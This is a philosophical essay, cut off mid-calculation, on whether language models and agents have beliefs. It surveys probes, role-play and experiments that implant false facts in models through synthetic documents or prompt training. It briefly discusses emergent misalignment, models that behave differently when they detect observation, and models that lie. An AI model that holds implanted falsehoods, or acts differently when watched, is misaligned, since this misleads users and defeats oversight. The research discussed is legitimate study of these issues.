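Galen Strawson imagines a species called the Weather Watchers in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are rooted to the ground and passionately interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, hopes and, it seems, beliefs, such as the belief that it will rain before evening. But they can't move or communicate, and Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to behave in any way.

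The Watchers have no disposition to run for shelter, though a follower of Braithwaite might say that they would run if they had legs. A disposition has to belong to the creature as it is, and giving the Watchers legs and the nerves to control them would turn them into a different kind of creature. A paralysed dreamer does have the disposition, because her brain is ready to make her run and something is blocking the signals, whereas the Watchers have nothing to unblock. If the Watchers are possible, belief doesn't require a readiness to act.

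Price's multiform disposition fits the Watchers much better. A Watcher who sees dark clouds and believes that it will rain also expects puddles, looks forward to them and is disappointed when the sky clears. Her belief has a functional role, although nobody else can see its effects. Strawson's case seems to depend on these effects. Imagine a Watcher who experiences dark clouds, then a dry evening, and never expects or infers anything. It is no longer obvious that she believes it will rain, just as it was not obvious that James's new-born mind believed in its candle. Strawson might say that expecting is a kind of experience, and that the Watcher believes because of what it is like for her to expect rain. A functionalist would say that her state counts as expecting because it leads to disappointment when the rain doesn't come.

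### Behaviour without experience

Philosophical zombies are the reverse of the Weather Watchers. A zombie is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Chalmers and others use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. A zombie in the windowless office would notice the wet coat, phone the neighbour and take an umbrella. If it then found the street dry, it would stop and say "That's odd." If a belief is a state with a certain functional role, the zombie believed that it was raining.

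John Searle denies that belief is a matter of what a state does. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he holds that every real mental state is either conscious or the kind of thing that could become conscious. His argument is that people always think of things in particular ways. A woman who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O. Anything that brings her water also brings her H2O, so he thinks her behaviour can't settle which of them she wants, and only the way she consciously thinks of it can. Searle takes an unconscious belief to be the brain's capacity to produce a conscious one.

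A functionalist can reply that the woman's behaviour would differ, since she would ignore a bottle labelled "H2O" and pick up one labelled "water". Searle answers that her use of the labels raises the same question again, about how she understands *them*. But the functionalist can appeal to a whole network of such differences, and it isn't clear that consciousness alone would answer the question any better. According to Putnam and Wittgenstein, a conscious image doesn't settle how a person understands it either.

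Declan Smithies rejects Searle's argument but reaches a similar conclusion in "The Mental Lives of Zombies" (2012). He accepts that there are unconscious representations, since psychologists need them to explain how vision works. His argument concerns the rationality of beliefs, which he thinks depends on what people's conscious experience gives them reason to believe. For example, people with *blindsight*, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, can often guess correctly where an object is, although they say they see nothing there. Their brains have the information, but it doesn't seem to give them a reason to believe that the object is there. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Smithies identifies beliefs by the conscious judgments they dispose people to make. On this view, a zombie has no beliefs because it makes no conscious judgments.

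But people with blindsight also differ from other people in what they can do. They usually guess only when an experimenter prompts them, and they don't spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind area. A functionalist can say that this is why they have no reason to believe the glass is there. To test Smithies's claim, one would need a patient who used the information as freely and confidently as anyone with normal sight but had no visual experience. People disagree much more about what that patient would have reason to believe.

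Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have a more basic reason to deny that the zombie has beliefs. If experience is the source of all content, nothing in the zombie represents rain, so it has nothing to believe. Mendelovici applies this theory to belief in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, and takes seriously the possibility that beliefs are like the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone looks. She argues that people have standing beliefs because they ascribe them to themselves. A person who isn't thinking about Paris believes that the Eiffel Tower is there if she is disposed to accept this content as her own when it comes to mind. A zombie can't ascribe a content to itself, because it has no experience to give its states content.

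Some functionalists reply that zombies are impossible. If experience is a matter of functional role, an exact duplicate of a person in the same circumstances has experiences too, and anyone who thinks they are imagining a zombie has left something out. Other functionalists allow that zombies may be possible but say that they have beliefs. A zombie's colleagues could rely on what it told them about the weather, and they would explain its surprise at the dry street as they would explain anyone else's.

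Ordinary usage lends some support to the second reply. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) found that people are willing to say that a corporation believes or intends something, but think it odd to say that it is feeling great joy. So the ordinary concept of belief seems less closely tied to experience than the concept of joy. This is weak evidence about zombies, though, since people may be speaking loosely about corporations, and a corporation also has conscious members.

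In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), Schwitzgebel offers a compromise in which a belief is made up of dispositions to act, to reason and to have certain conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. On this account, the zombie and the Weather Watcher each have a large but different part of what people normally have when they believe something. This is a sensible description of both, but it leaves open whether consciousness is essential to belief.

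### What this means for a stream of qualia

If the sequence of the white glare, the cold floor, the scratching and the small grey patch that moves had no effects on anything else in the person's mind, she wouldn't expect more scratching, conclude that the cat had been lazy, or be surprised to find that the patch was a sock. On the functional theory, she then wouldn't believe that there was a mouse, however vivid the sequence was and even if it represented one.

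If the sequence does have these effects, she may well believe in the mouse. But an exactly similar sequence without those effects would not have been a belief, so the qualia don't make it one. Some functionalists could still say that the sequence itself is her belief for as long as it lasts, in the way that a bottle cap can be a pawn when someone has lost a chess piece. The players really do move the cap around the board, but it is a pawn because of how they use it, which nobody could discover by examining the cap alone.

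Searle and Smithies oppose functionalism, but they don't say that any sequence of experiences is a belief. They require beliefs to be connected to consciousness, which leaves room for other requirements. Mendelovici comes closest to saying that content alone makes a state a belief. She thinks that attitudes differ in their content, so that desiring rain might be representing rain as good. This threatens to restart the regress, which Mendelovici avoids by making acceptance the default. In her view, to represent rain is to accept that it is raining, and someone who merely entertains the thought has added something like "which may not be true".

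That addition doesn't seem to separate the two. A careful person thinks many of her beliefs may not be true but still holds them. Mendelovici also doesn't count sensory states as beliefs, because she takes beliefs to have much thinner conscious contents than perceptions do. Someone with an occurrent belief about the Eiffel Tower may have little in mind except some words and a rough image. The rest of what she believes depends on what she is disposed to say she means by them, and that disposition is not part of the stream.

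## By what standard could a computer system be said to believe?

Suppose three computer systems receive evidence of a mouse in a bathroom. A camera films the room and stores the frames. A video model, trained to predict the next frame of a film from the earlier ones, processes the same footage. A language-model agent, a program that can write text and take actions such as sending messages and placing orders, reads an email from someone who has seen the mouse and orders a trap. For each system, we can ask whether anything in it represents the mouse and whether anything in it plays the part of commitment.

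The camera is the closest mechanical equivalent of a stream of experience with nothing added. Its frames carry information about the mouse, because someone could learn about the mouse by watching them. But as Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?*, carrying information isn't believing. People can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a state that represents something must also guide what the system does and be capable of being wrong. A frame can be wrong in a sense, since the camera's makers meant it to show what is in front of the lens. But the camera does nothing differently when a frame shows a mouse, and only the people who watch the footage use it.

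The video model does use the information. When the mouse runs behind the bath, the model can predict the next few seconds well only if some internal state tracks the hidden mouse. Researchers have found such states in Othello-GPT, a simpler predictor trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal states, and when they altered the state for one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A video model's states could also be wrong. If the mouse slips into a hole behind the bath, the model will still predict that it comes out at the other end.

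This prediction resembles an expectation, and believers expect things, but nothing in the video model's state amounts to taking a mouse to be in a bathroom. The state concerns how the footage continues. The model makes the same kind of prediction for a cartoon, and whether a mouse is real or drawn affects its predictions only where the two move differently.

The agent comes closer to having a belief. If a second email explains that the grey thing was a sock, it cancels the order. If its user asks for a story about a mouse in the bathroom, it writes the story and orders nothing. This behavior at least roughly reflects the difference between believing that it is raining and daydreaming about rain.

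### Next words, activations and probes

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the result back in.

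Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot. An agent is a chatbot with tools, such as a web browser, and a loop that feeds the tools' results back to the model.

A model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers, then changes these numbers through many layers of calculation, using information from earlier tokens. These temporary numbers are its *activations*. Its weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

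A *probe* is a separate and much simpler program that reads information from a model's activations. Researchers might give it the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true", and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false", but never the sentences themselves. If the probe can then sort new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones. The model may not use that information, so researchers test whether it does by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

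### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that people should describe a chatbot as playing a character. The character may have beliefs, but on this view it makes little sense to attribute beliefs literally to the chatbot. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. A person who said this in good faith would have a false belief. According to the paper, the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018.

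Shanahan and colleagues' best evidence comes from the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names, say, a teapot. If the player regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name something else that fits the earlier answers equally well, so it evidently never settled on an object. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in a hidden note. The example is convincing for the game, but a chatbot asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" however often the player regenerates the answer. Shanahan and colleagues can reply that nearly any character would say "Paris". That is true, but it means that a lack of commitment to a *character* doesn't show a lack of commitment to every fact.

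Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that playing a role normally requires an actor. An audience explains an improvised performance by what the actor believes and intends, even though nobody attributes the character's anger to the actor. If a chatbot has no beliefs, something else must explain how well it plays its part. One answer is that it resembles the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of the rest, and the result makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models, which drifted from voice to voice, but not later ones that keep up a stable character, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. He suggests that these later models may have beliefs to a limited degree.

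His objection shows that the performance needs an explanation, but the explanation needn't be a belief. A weather program can simulate a storm without containing wind or rain, as long as it contains accurate information about storms. Likewise, a chatbot that convincingly plays a knowledgeable character must contain a lot of knowledge, in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

Shanahan has since explained that he didn't mean to rule out beliefs in machines. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he asks when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats. He thinks it applies most clearly where people find something out and then act and speak differently, as when someone walks over to a pot to see whether it has water in it. A simple chatbot can't go and look. The word fits a model that takes in images better, one that can search the web better still, and a robot better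 than either. On this view the video model has a weak claim to belief, because it has images but doesn't act on them. An agent that could check the bathroom camera before it ordered a trap would have a much stronger claim.

### Representing the mouse and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat belief as a combination of internal representation and dispositions to act. They think that language models clearly have the representations. People who had seen mice wrote the text about mice, so a chain of causes leads from mice to the model's activations. This is a reply to the objection that a model trained only on text has had no contact with mice, and that its states might therefore have no more to do with mice than Putnam's spilled paint has to do with trees.

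A chain of causes may not be enough to give a state content, since Putnam also denied that people on a treeless planet who found a picture of a tree could then picture trees. But Goldstein and Levinstein also have evidence that the activations affect what models write, and that those for colours and directions are related to one another much as the colours and directions themselves are. Training also favours states that carry useful information, somewhat as evolution does. These are good reasons to think that language models cross the content gap, at least on theories that don't make experience the source of all content.

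It is less clear whether the models have the right dispositions to act. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and other *interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The agent's order makes sense if it wants to do what its user asked and believes that there is a mouse, whereas attributing a belief to the camera explains nothing. By this standard, a chess computer also has beliefs, because people predict its moves well by supposing that it wants to win and believes that its queen is in danger. Dennett readily accepted this. Shevlin replies that such "beliefs" are confined to one game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost everything people talk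 about and can combine to produce new conclusions.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution about attributing beliefs to agents. A user sets the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. These two points seem weak. An employee who orders a trap on her manager's instructions still believes there is a mouse, and a man with severe amnesia can believe it for as long as he remembers the email. Their most serious worry is that small changes in wording can change what a model does. If the agent orders a trap when the email says "mouse in the bathroom" but ignores one that says "the bathroom has a mouse in it", it is hard to say that a belief about a mouse explains the order.

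### Belief with an asterisk

Some philosophers think that a system's internal workings don't matter in their own right to whether it believes something. Schwitzgebel, who calls this view *superficialism*, compares believing something to being an extravert in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. An extravert's brain explains why she behaves and feels as she does, but anyone with the same dispositions would be equally extraverted, whatever was in their head. In his version, the surface includes conscious experience as well as behaviour, so a machine without experience could be at best a borderline believer.

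He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious, but they will still need a way to talk about what machines will do. For this purpose he introduces *belief\**, which is belief without any conscious aspect. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it to answer related questions, seldom denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the claim.

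Schwitzgebel's clearest example is a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday, not knowing that someone would secretly move them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. People would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that they will soon stop qualifying such statements with an asterisk.

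In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that the model didn't believe\* either answer. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so the example is useful mainly for showing how to apply the standard.

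The standard has more trouble with pretence. A chatbot that has agreed to play a flat-earth believer may say throughout a long conversation that the earth is flat, draw the obvious conclusions and deny having any doubts. Within that conversation it could meet nearly all of Schwitzgebel's conditions. He can answer that the dispositions must hold across many kinds of situation, and that an actor's don't. The way to test this is to look for something that would make the chatbot drop the part, as Van Leeuwen forgot about the imaginary monsters once he realised that his friend was really stuck in the mud. The chatbot was only pretending if it starts to give directions for a round earth when the user mentions that he is about to navigate a real ship across the Pacific.

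### What separates believing from encoding

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look for belief in a model's internal states. People's beliefs are usually easier to infer from behaviour, because people can make bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. A language model can't spend its winnings, but researchers can inspect and alter all its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for an internal state that resembles belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

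*Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. They have to test this on settled facts, such as the locations of cities, rather than on disputed questions, such as whether people have free will. *Coherence* requires the decoded answers to fit together. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. *Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. *Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it computes its output, as believers draw on their beliefs.

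A good encyclopedia on a disk meets the first three criteria. Its entries are accurate and consistent, and one method of reading works for all of them. But it doesn't believe anything, because the disk never does anything with the entries. Use is therefore the only one of these criteria that separates believing from merely encoding. Uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, mainly makes the state useful to researchers, and belief doesn't require a mind to store all its beliefs in the same form.

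Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the standard of use with a model that chooses an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that seems to represent falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably relying on the state they altered.

But a predictor of text might also rely on a state that represents what most people *say*. This would agree with the truth on most settled facts, so accuracy and coherence can't rule it out. Some early probes did pick up something other than truth, and failed on sentences that contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein's remark that true beliefs help liars as much as honest people suggests a further test. Someone who wants to send a burglar to the wrong house needs to know which is the right one. If altering a single state changed how a model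 informed people, deceived them and repaired a program, that state would serve much of the function of a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that use is enough for belief. Like Velleman, they think a belief is defective if it is false. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, it would not be defective by the standard of the model's task. So the model's picture of the world isn't a belief, even if it happens to be true. The same reasoning applies to the video model, whose task is to get the footage right.

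They think further training can change this. When people reward a model for truthful answers, its states may acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text that someone chose because it was true, could have the same effect. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that people reward answers they *think* are true. Another is that a model's history would matter even when it made no difference to the model. Suppose two developers use the same true texts and end up with identical weights, but only one of them chose the texts because they were true. On this account, one model might have beliefs and the other none, though both would give the same answers and guide robots in the same way. That is hard to accept unless one already thinks belief depends on what a state is for.

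### Is producing "yes" a way of assenting?

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, which they call the *Minimal Assent Connection*. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition, and look at the probabilities of its possible replies. Let A be the total probability of all the replies that express assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let D be the total for all those that express dissent. The model's *credence*, or strength of belief, is then

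credence in p = A / (A + D).

Suppose that after reading the email, the agent's model gives assent a probability of 0.45 and dissent 0.05 when someone asks whether there is a mouse in the bathroom. The remaining 0.5 goes to evasive replies, such as that an AI can't comment on people's homes. Dividing 0.45 by the total for assent and dissent, 0.5, gives a credence of 0.9. Without the division, the model's evasiveness would look like doubt. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure" so that they can check whether a model's statements about its own confidence match its credence.

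The name recalls the old theory of assent, in which to assent is to take something to be true. A probability of saying "yes" is not such an act. A model trained only to predict text gives "yes" a high probability when "yes" would probably come next, as it would after "Is the earth flat?" in a transcript of a flat-earthers' meeting. This is closer to expecting someone else to assent than to assenting. Hofweber and colleagues don't claim that the probability is itself assent. Their formula assumes that the model has beliefs and gives the strength of its *revealed* beliefs, meaning those that show in its answers. It would give the wrong result for a model that lied.

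Even an honest believer's probability of saying "yes" can differ from the strength of the belief. Price's distinction between preference and confidence shows why. A woman who thinks it 70 per cent likely that there is a mouse may say "yes" every time someone asks, because that is the answer she prefers. The formula would give her a credence of 1. Millière and Buckner report a general version of this worry from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that nobody has explained how to derive a credence in a proposition from the probability of a word.

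### Behaviour as a check on what is inside

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify beliefs by looking inside a model unless they also study what it does in many situations. They cite Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A state of acceptance could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria quite well, since people use what they accept, keep it fairly consistent and accept things on many subjects. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones therefore doesn't show whether the model believes the true ones or only accepts them.

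Friedman and Duede say that belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. So researchers should vary the evidence and the stakes separately. The agent might order a two-pound trap at once but ask for confirmation before booking a fumigation that would force the family out for a week. This alone wouldn't show that it lacked a belief, because Bratman's man also checks a ladder that he believes is sound. Researchers would have to check whether the agent's estimate of the chance of a mouse stayed the same while its willingness to act changed.

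Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight. One has to see birds flying before one can ask what feathers contribute. For a language model, they think the equivalent is to observe it in conversation, and they suggest varying the prompts, the tools and how much of the earlier exchange the model can use.

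Friedman and Duede are right that a list of features can't make an internal state a belief if nobody knows what the state does in practice. But behaviour can mislead too. As they mention, a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and researchers would then need to look inside it to find out which behaviour to trust. Their view allows for this, since they want behaviour to guide the study of a model's insides, not to replace it. They also think that people can settle many practical questions about how far to trust these systems without deciding whether the systems have beliefs.

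### Who would the believer be?

A person who believes there is a mouse has one body and one history. With a language model, the believer could be at least three different things: the trained network, a single running conversation or the character the chatbot plays.

The network can run thousands of conversations at once. In one, a user reports a mouse in her bathroom, and in another, a user says there is no mouse in that same bathroom. If the network were the believer, it would apparently believe both claims. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying system has any beliefs of its own. But a lasting grasp of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is available in every conversation and doesn't come from any of them, so the network is the natural place to look for it.

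Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights hold something like standing representations, while its activations are like occurrent ones. They use this distinction to answer an argument based on Helton's principle that a believer must be able to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The weights don't change after training, so what they hold may not count as belief, but the activations change when a user supplies new information. The model might then have occurrent beliefs without any standing ones, which is the reverse of Crane's view that only lasting states are beliefs.

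The conversation is a better candidate for holding the belief about the mouse. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. This removes the contradiction about the bathroom, but it also makes the believer short-lived. Shevlin notes that what a model picks up from a user usually lasts only as long as the conversation, or stays with that user's account if the system has a memory. Within the conversation, however, the email functions as a standing belief. The program feeds it back to the model at every step, so it can still affect what the agent does an hour later.

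The remaining candidate for the believer is the character the system plays. If a user asks for a story in which Sherlock Holmes finds a mouse in the bathroom, Holmes believes in the mouse, but only in the story. The helpful assistant who answers emails may also be a character, as Shanahan and colleagues say, but they admit that the difference between playing someone who acts and really acting starts to look unimportant once a system can affect the world. Holmes's belief never leads anyone to buy a trap, but the assistant's leads the running program to order one, so there is little reason to attribute the assistant's belief to the character and not to the program.

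## What do experiments on language models show about commitment?

When a language model plays Charles Darwin in 1882, it will say that light travels through an invisible aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model in such a role also treats the claim as true.

They used 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Machiavelli, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have known to be false. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One way they gave it a character was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, here on 300 questions answered in character. When asked who it was and when it lived, the fine-tuned model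 answered as the character 98 per cent of the time.

To see what had changed inside the model, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In another test, they wrote one of these beliefs into a conversation as something the model had just said, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. The model defended the false claim 14.2 per cent of the time, but it defended the character's true beliefs 64.9 per cent of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. It often retracted the false claim while still talking as the character.

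This resembles saying something without assenting to it. An actor can deliver a line about a mouse with complete conviction, but after the play he won't defend it or buy a trap. The fine-tuned model likewise said what a believer would say, but it seldom stood by those statements, and it reasoned from them in only about a third of the follow-up questions.

Other training had deeper effects. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it hostile or dishonest on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In a version of Llama trained this way, the probe scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider set of false statements, the model defended 56 per cent when challenged and reasoned from 82 per cent. The comparison with Darwin isn't exact, because the two models faced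 different claims. A model may hold on to outdated physics less firmly than to a malicious view of history for reasons unrelated to role-play.

### What the probes may be tracking

Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough kind of character training, which included having the model write about itself as the character. It then defended 62 per cent of the character's false beliefs, a slightly higher share than the misaligned model defended of its own falsehoods. But its probe scores had risen by only 0.124, less than half the misaligned model's increase. The two models therefore seemed about equally committed judging by their behaviour, but not judging by the probes. This supports Friedman and Duede's case for studying behaviour as well.

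The probes may be tracking something other than belief, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text, as Sturgeon and colleagues mention. Their figures give some support to this worry. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, when the model was not playing a character. Even the earlier score is far above the average for false statements. The claim that an aether carries light sounds more like real physics than most false statements do, and the probe may be partly responding to that.

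They did rule out the possibility that the truth probe was only detecting what the character would say. A second probe, trained to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject, was right 95 per cent of the time, but it relied on a pattern in the activations almost unrelated to the one for truth. The truth probe's scores also weakly predicted which claims the model would defend. The model defended roughly 7 per cent of low-scoring statements and 27 per cent of high-scoring ones.

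### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees

Role-play mostly leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change it. For each of 24 false claims, they had an AI system write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law.

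To measure how deeply the model held a false fact, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing a program for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that someone had trained it on a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue with it for four turns. The fine-tuned model used most of the false facts in its work and kept to them when challenged. When they only stated a false fact in the prompt, the model also used it, but often gave it up when challenged.

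Training on the absurd facts gave mixed results. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with the cricketer who doesn't follow her own advice, there may be no definite answer to whether the model believed the law.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test by training probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model. These probes caught most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible. But the difference they detected in the model's activations needn't be disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of those words.

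### Documents that admit they are false

In some experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and written to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false, and another said the document was fake and came from "Makebelievistan". When shown one of these documents and asked about it, the model easily recognised that the contents were false. Yet training on them implanted plausible claims about as well as training on documents without notices. The notices made the training less effective only for absurd claims.

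Training isn't much like reading. It only makes the words of a document more probable, and the words about cakes are the same with or without a warning above them. The model can therefore learn to produce them without first taking them to be true, so although it seems to believe whatever it reads, it isn't a clear example of Spinoza's theory. The experiment shows that a model can retain a claim without the warning attached to it. This is also the safest interpretation of Gilbert's results, since the model resembles his distracted readers.

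One variation did prevent the model from acquiring the belief. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered as if it had never been trained on those claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document was only partly effective.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play without changing its ordinary answers. That part would resemble the "possible world box" that Nichols and Stich added to their account of the mind to explain imagination. Alternatively, the model may simply have learned to talk this way only when the instruction was present. These explanations may be compatible. A child pretending to be an elephant also acts like one only during the game, and what the child pretends is separate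 from what the child believes partly because it stops guiding behaviour when the game ends.

### Using a fact without owning it

Cohen's lawyer accepts that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial. If someone asks her at dinner whether he did it, she might say that her instructions are that he didn't. Language models often treat facts in a prompt in a similar way. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train models not to do this.

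Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it used the fact and never mentioned where the fact came from. The original model usually used the fact, but wrote things like "the provided facts say". They then fine-tuned the model on documents about other false facts, with each fact stated in the same part of the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the rate of answers showing belief rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on a hundred facts, and to 0.86 after ten thousand. The fine-tuned model presented the fact as its own knowledge and sometimes invented authorities to support it. It was less consistent when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that reliable sources disagreed. Models trained on a single false fact, as in the work of Slocum and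 colleagues, kept to the false fact more often when challenged this way.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. The rate rose again, but they warn that this reward makes the measure harder to trust. A lawyer who loses her bonus whenever she mentions her instructions will stop mentioning them, whatever she thinks of her client. So they also used a method that translates a model's activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, a false fact produced many such words. In the trained models, it produced no more than a true fact did. This is some evidence that the model wasn't silently rejecting the claim, though a state can fail to register a claim as false without being a belief that it is true.

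### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

A belief should show up in many different answers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this, using 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, the model read about a patient who might have kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the result of a social science experiment. For each case, the model responded to 16 separate prompts. In some it estimated how probable something was, and in others it made a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet.

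Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For each prompt, α sets the model's tendency to answer yes, and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply its answer depends on *z*. If the model had no consistent view of the patient, no single value of *z* would fit all its answers.

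Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when they fitted their formula in two areas and applied it in the third. Weaker models were much less predictable.

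The formula also helps explain the woman who thinks a mouse 70 per cent likely but says "yes" every time someone asks. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, her β is very high, so her answer switches from no to yes at a certain degree of belief and reveals little about how far above that point she is. The strongest models behaved much like this. Their confidence can still be measured by asking them for decisions that require different degrees of confidence, or for a probability. For the best models, that one stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

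Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not. The bet is worth taking if the chance of illness is above one third, so a model should treat it exactly like an instruction to say yes above 33 per cent. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder tested for it.

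A simple medical calculator that printed its risk estimate in 16 formats would get a perfect score on this test for kidney disease, and few people would say that it believed anything. The models did more, since they showed the same pattern with werewolves and bets. Still, each case was a single decision about a stated question, so the experiments could not show whether the model would look for evidence or be guided by its view an hour later. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

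To explore who the believer might be, they also had two of the models reason about a patient's case several times from scratch, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Separate conversations with the same network can therefore reach different views of the same patient, though those views tend to be similar.

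### The belief-action gap

An agent may have the right information but act as if it didn't. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this gap by comparing what an agent does with the best it could have done given its own information.

Suppose an agent has one trap and must put it in the bathroom or the kitchen. A probe of its activations gives an 80 per cent probability that the mouse is in the bathroom and 20 per cent that it is in the kitchen. Its past choices suggest that it values catching the mouse at 10 and missing it at 0. The expected value of each choice is then

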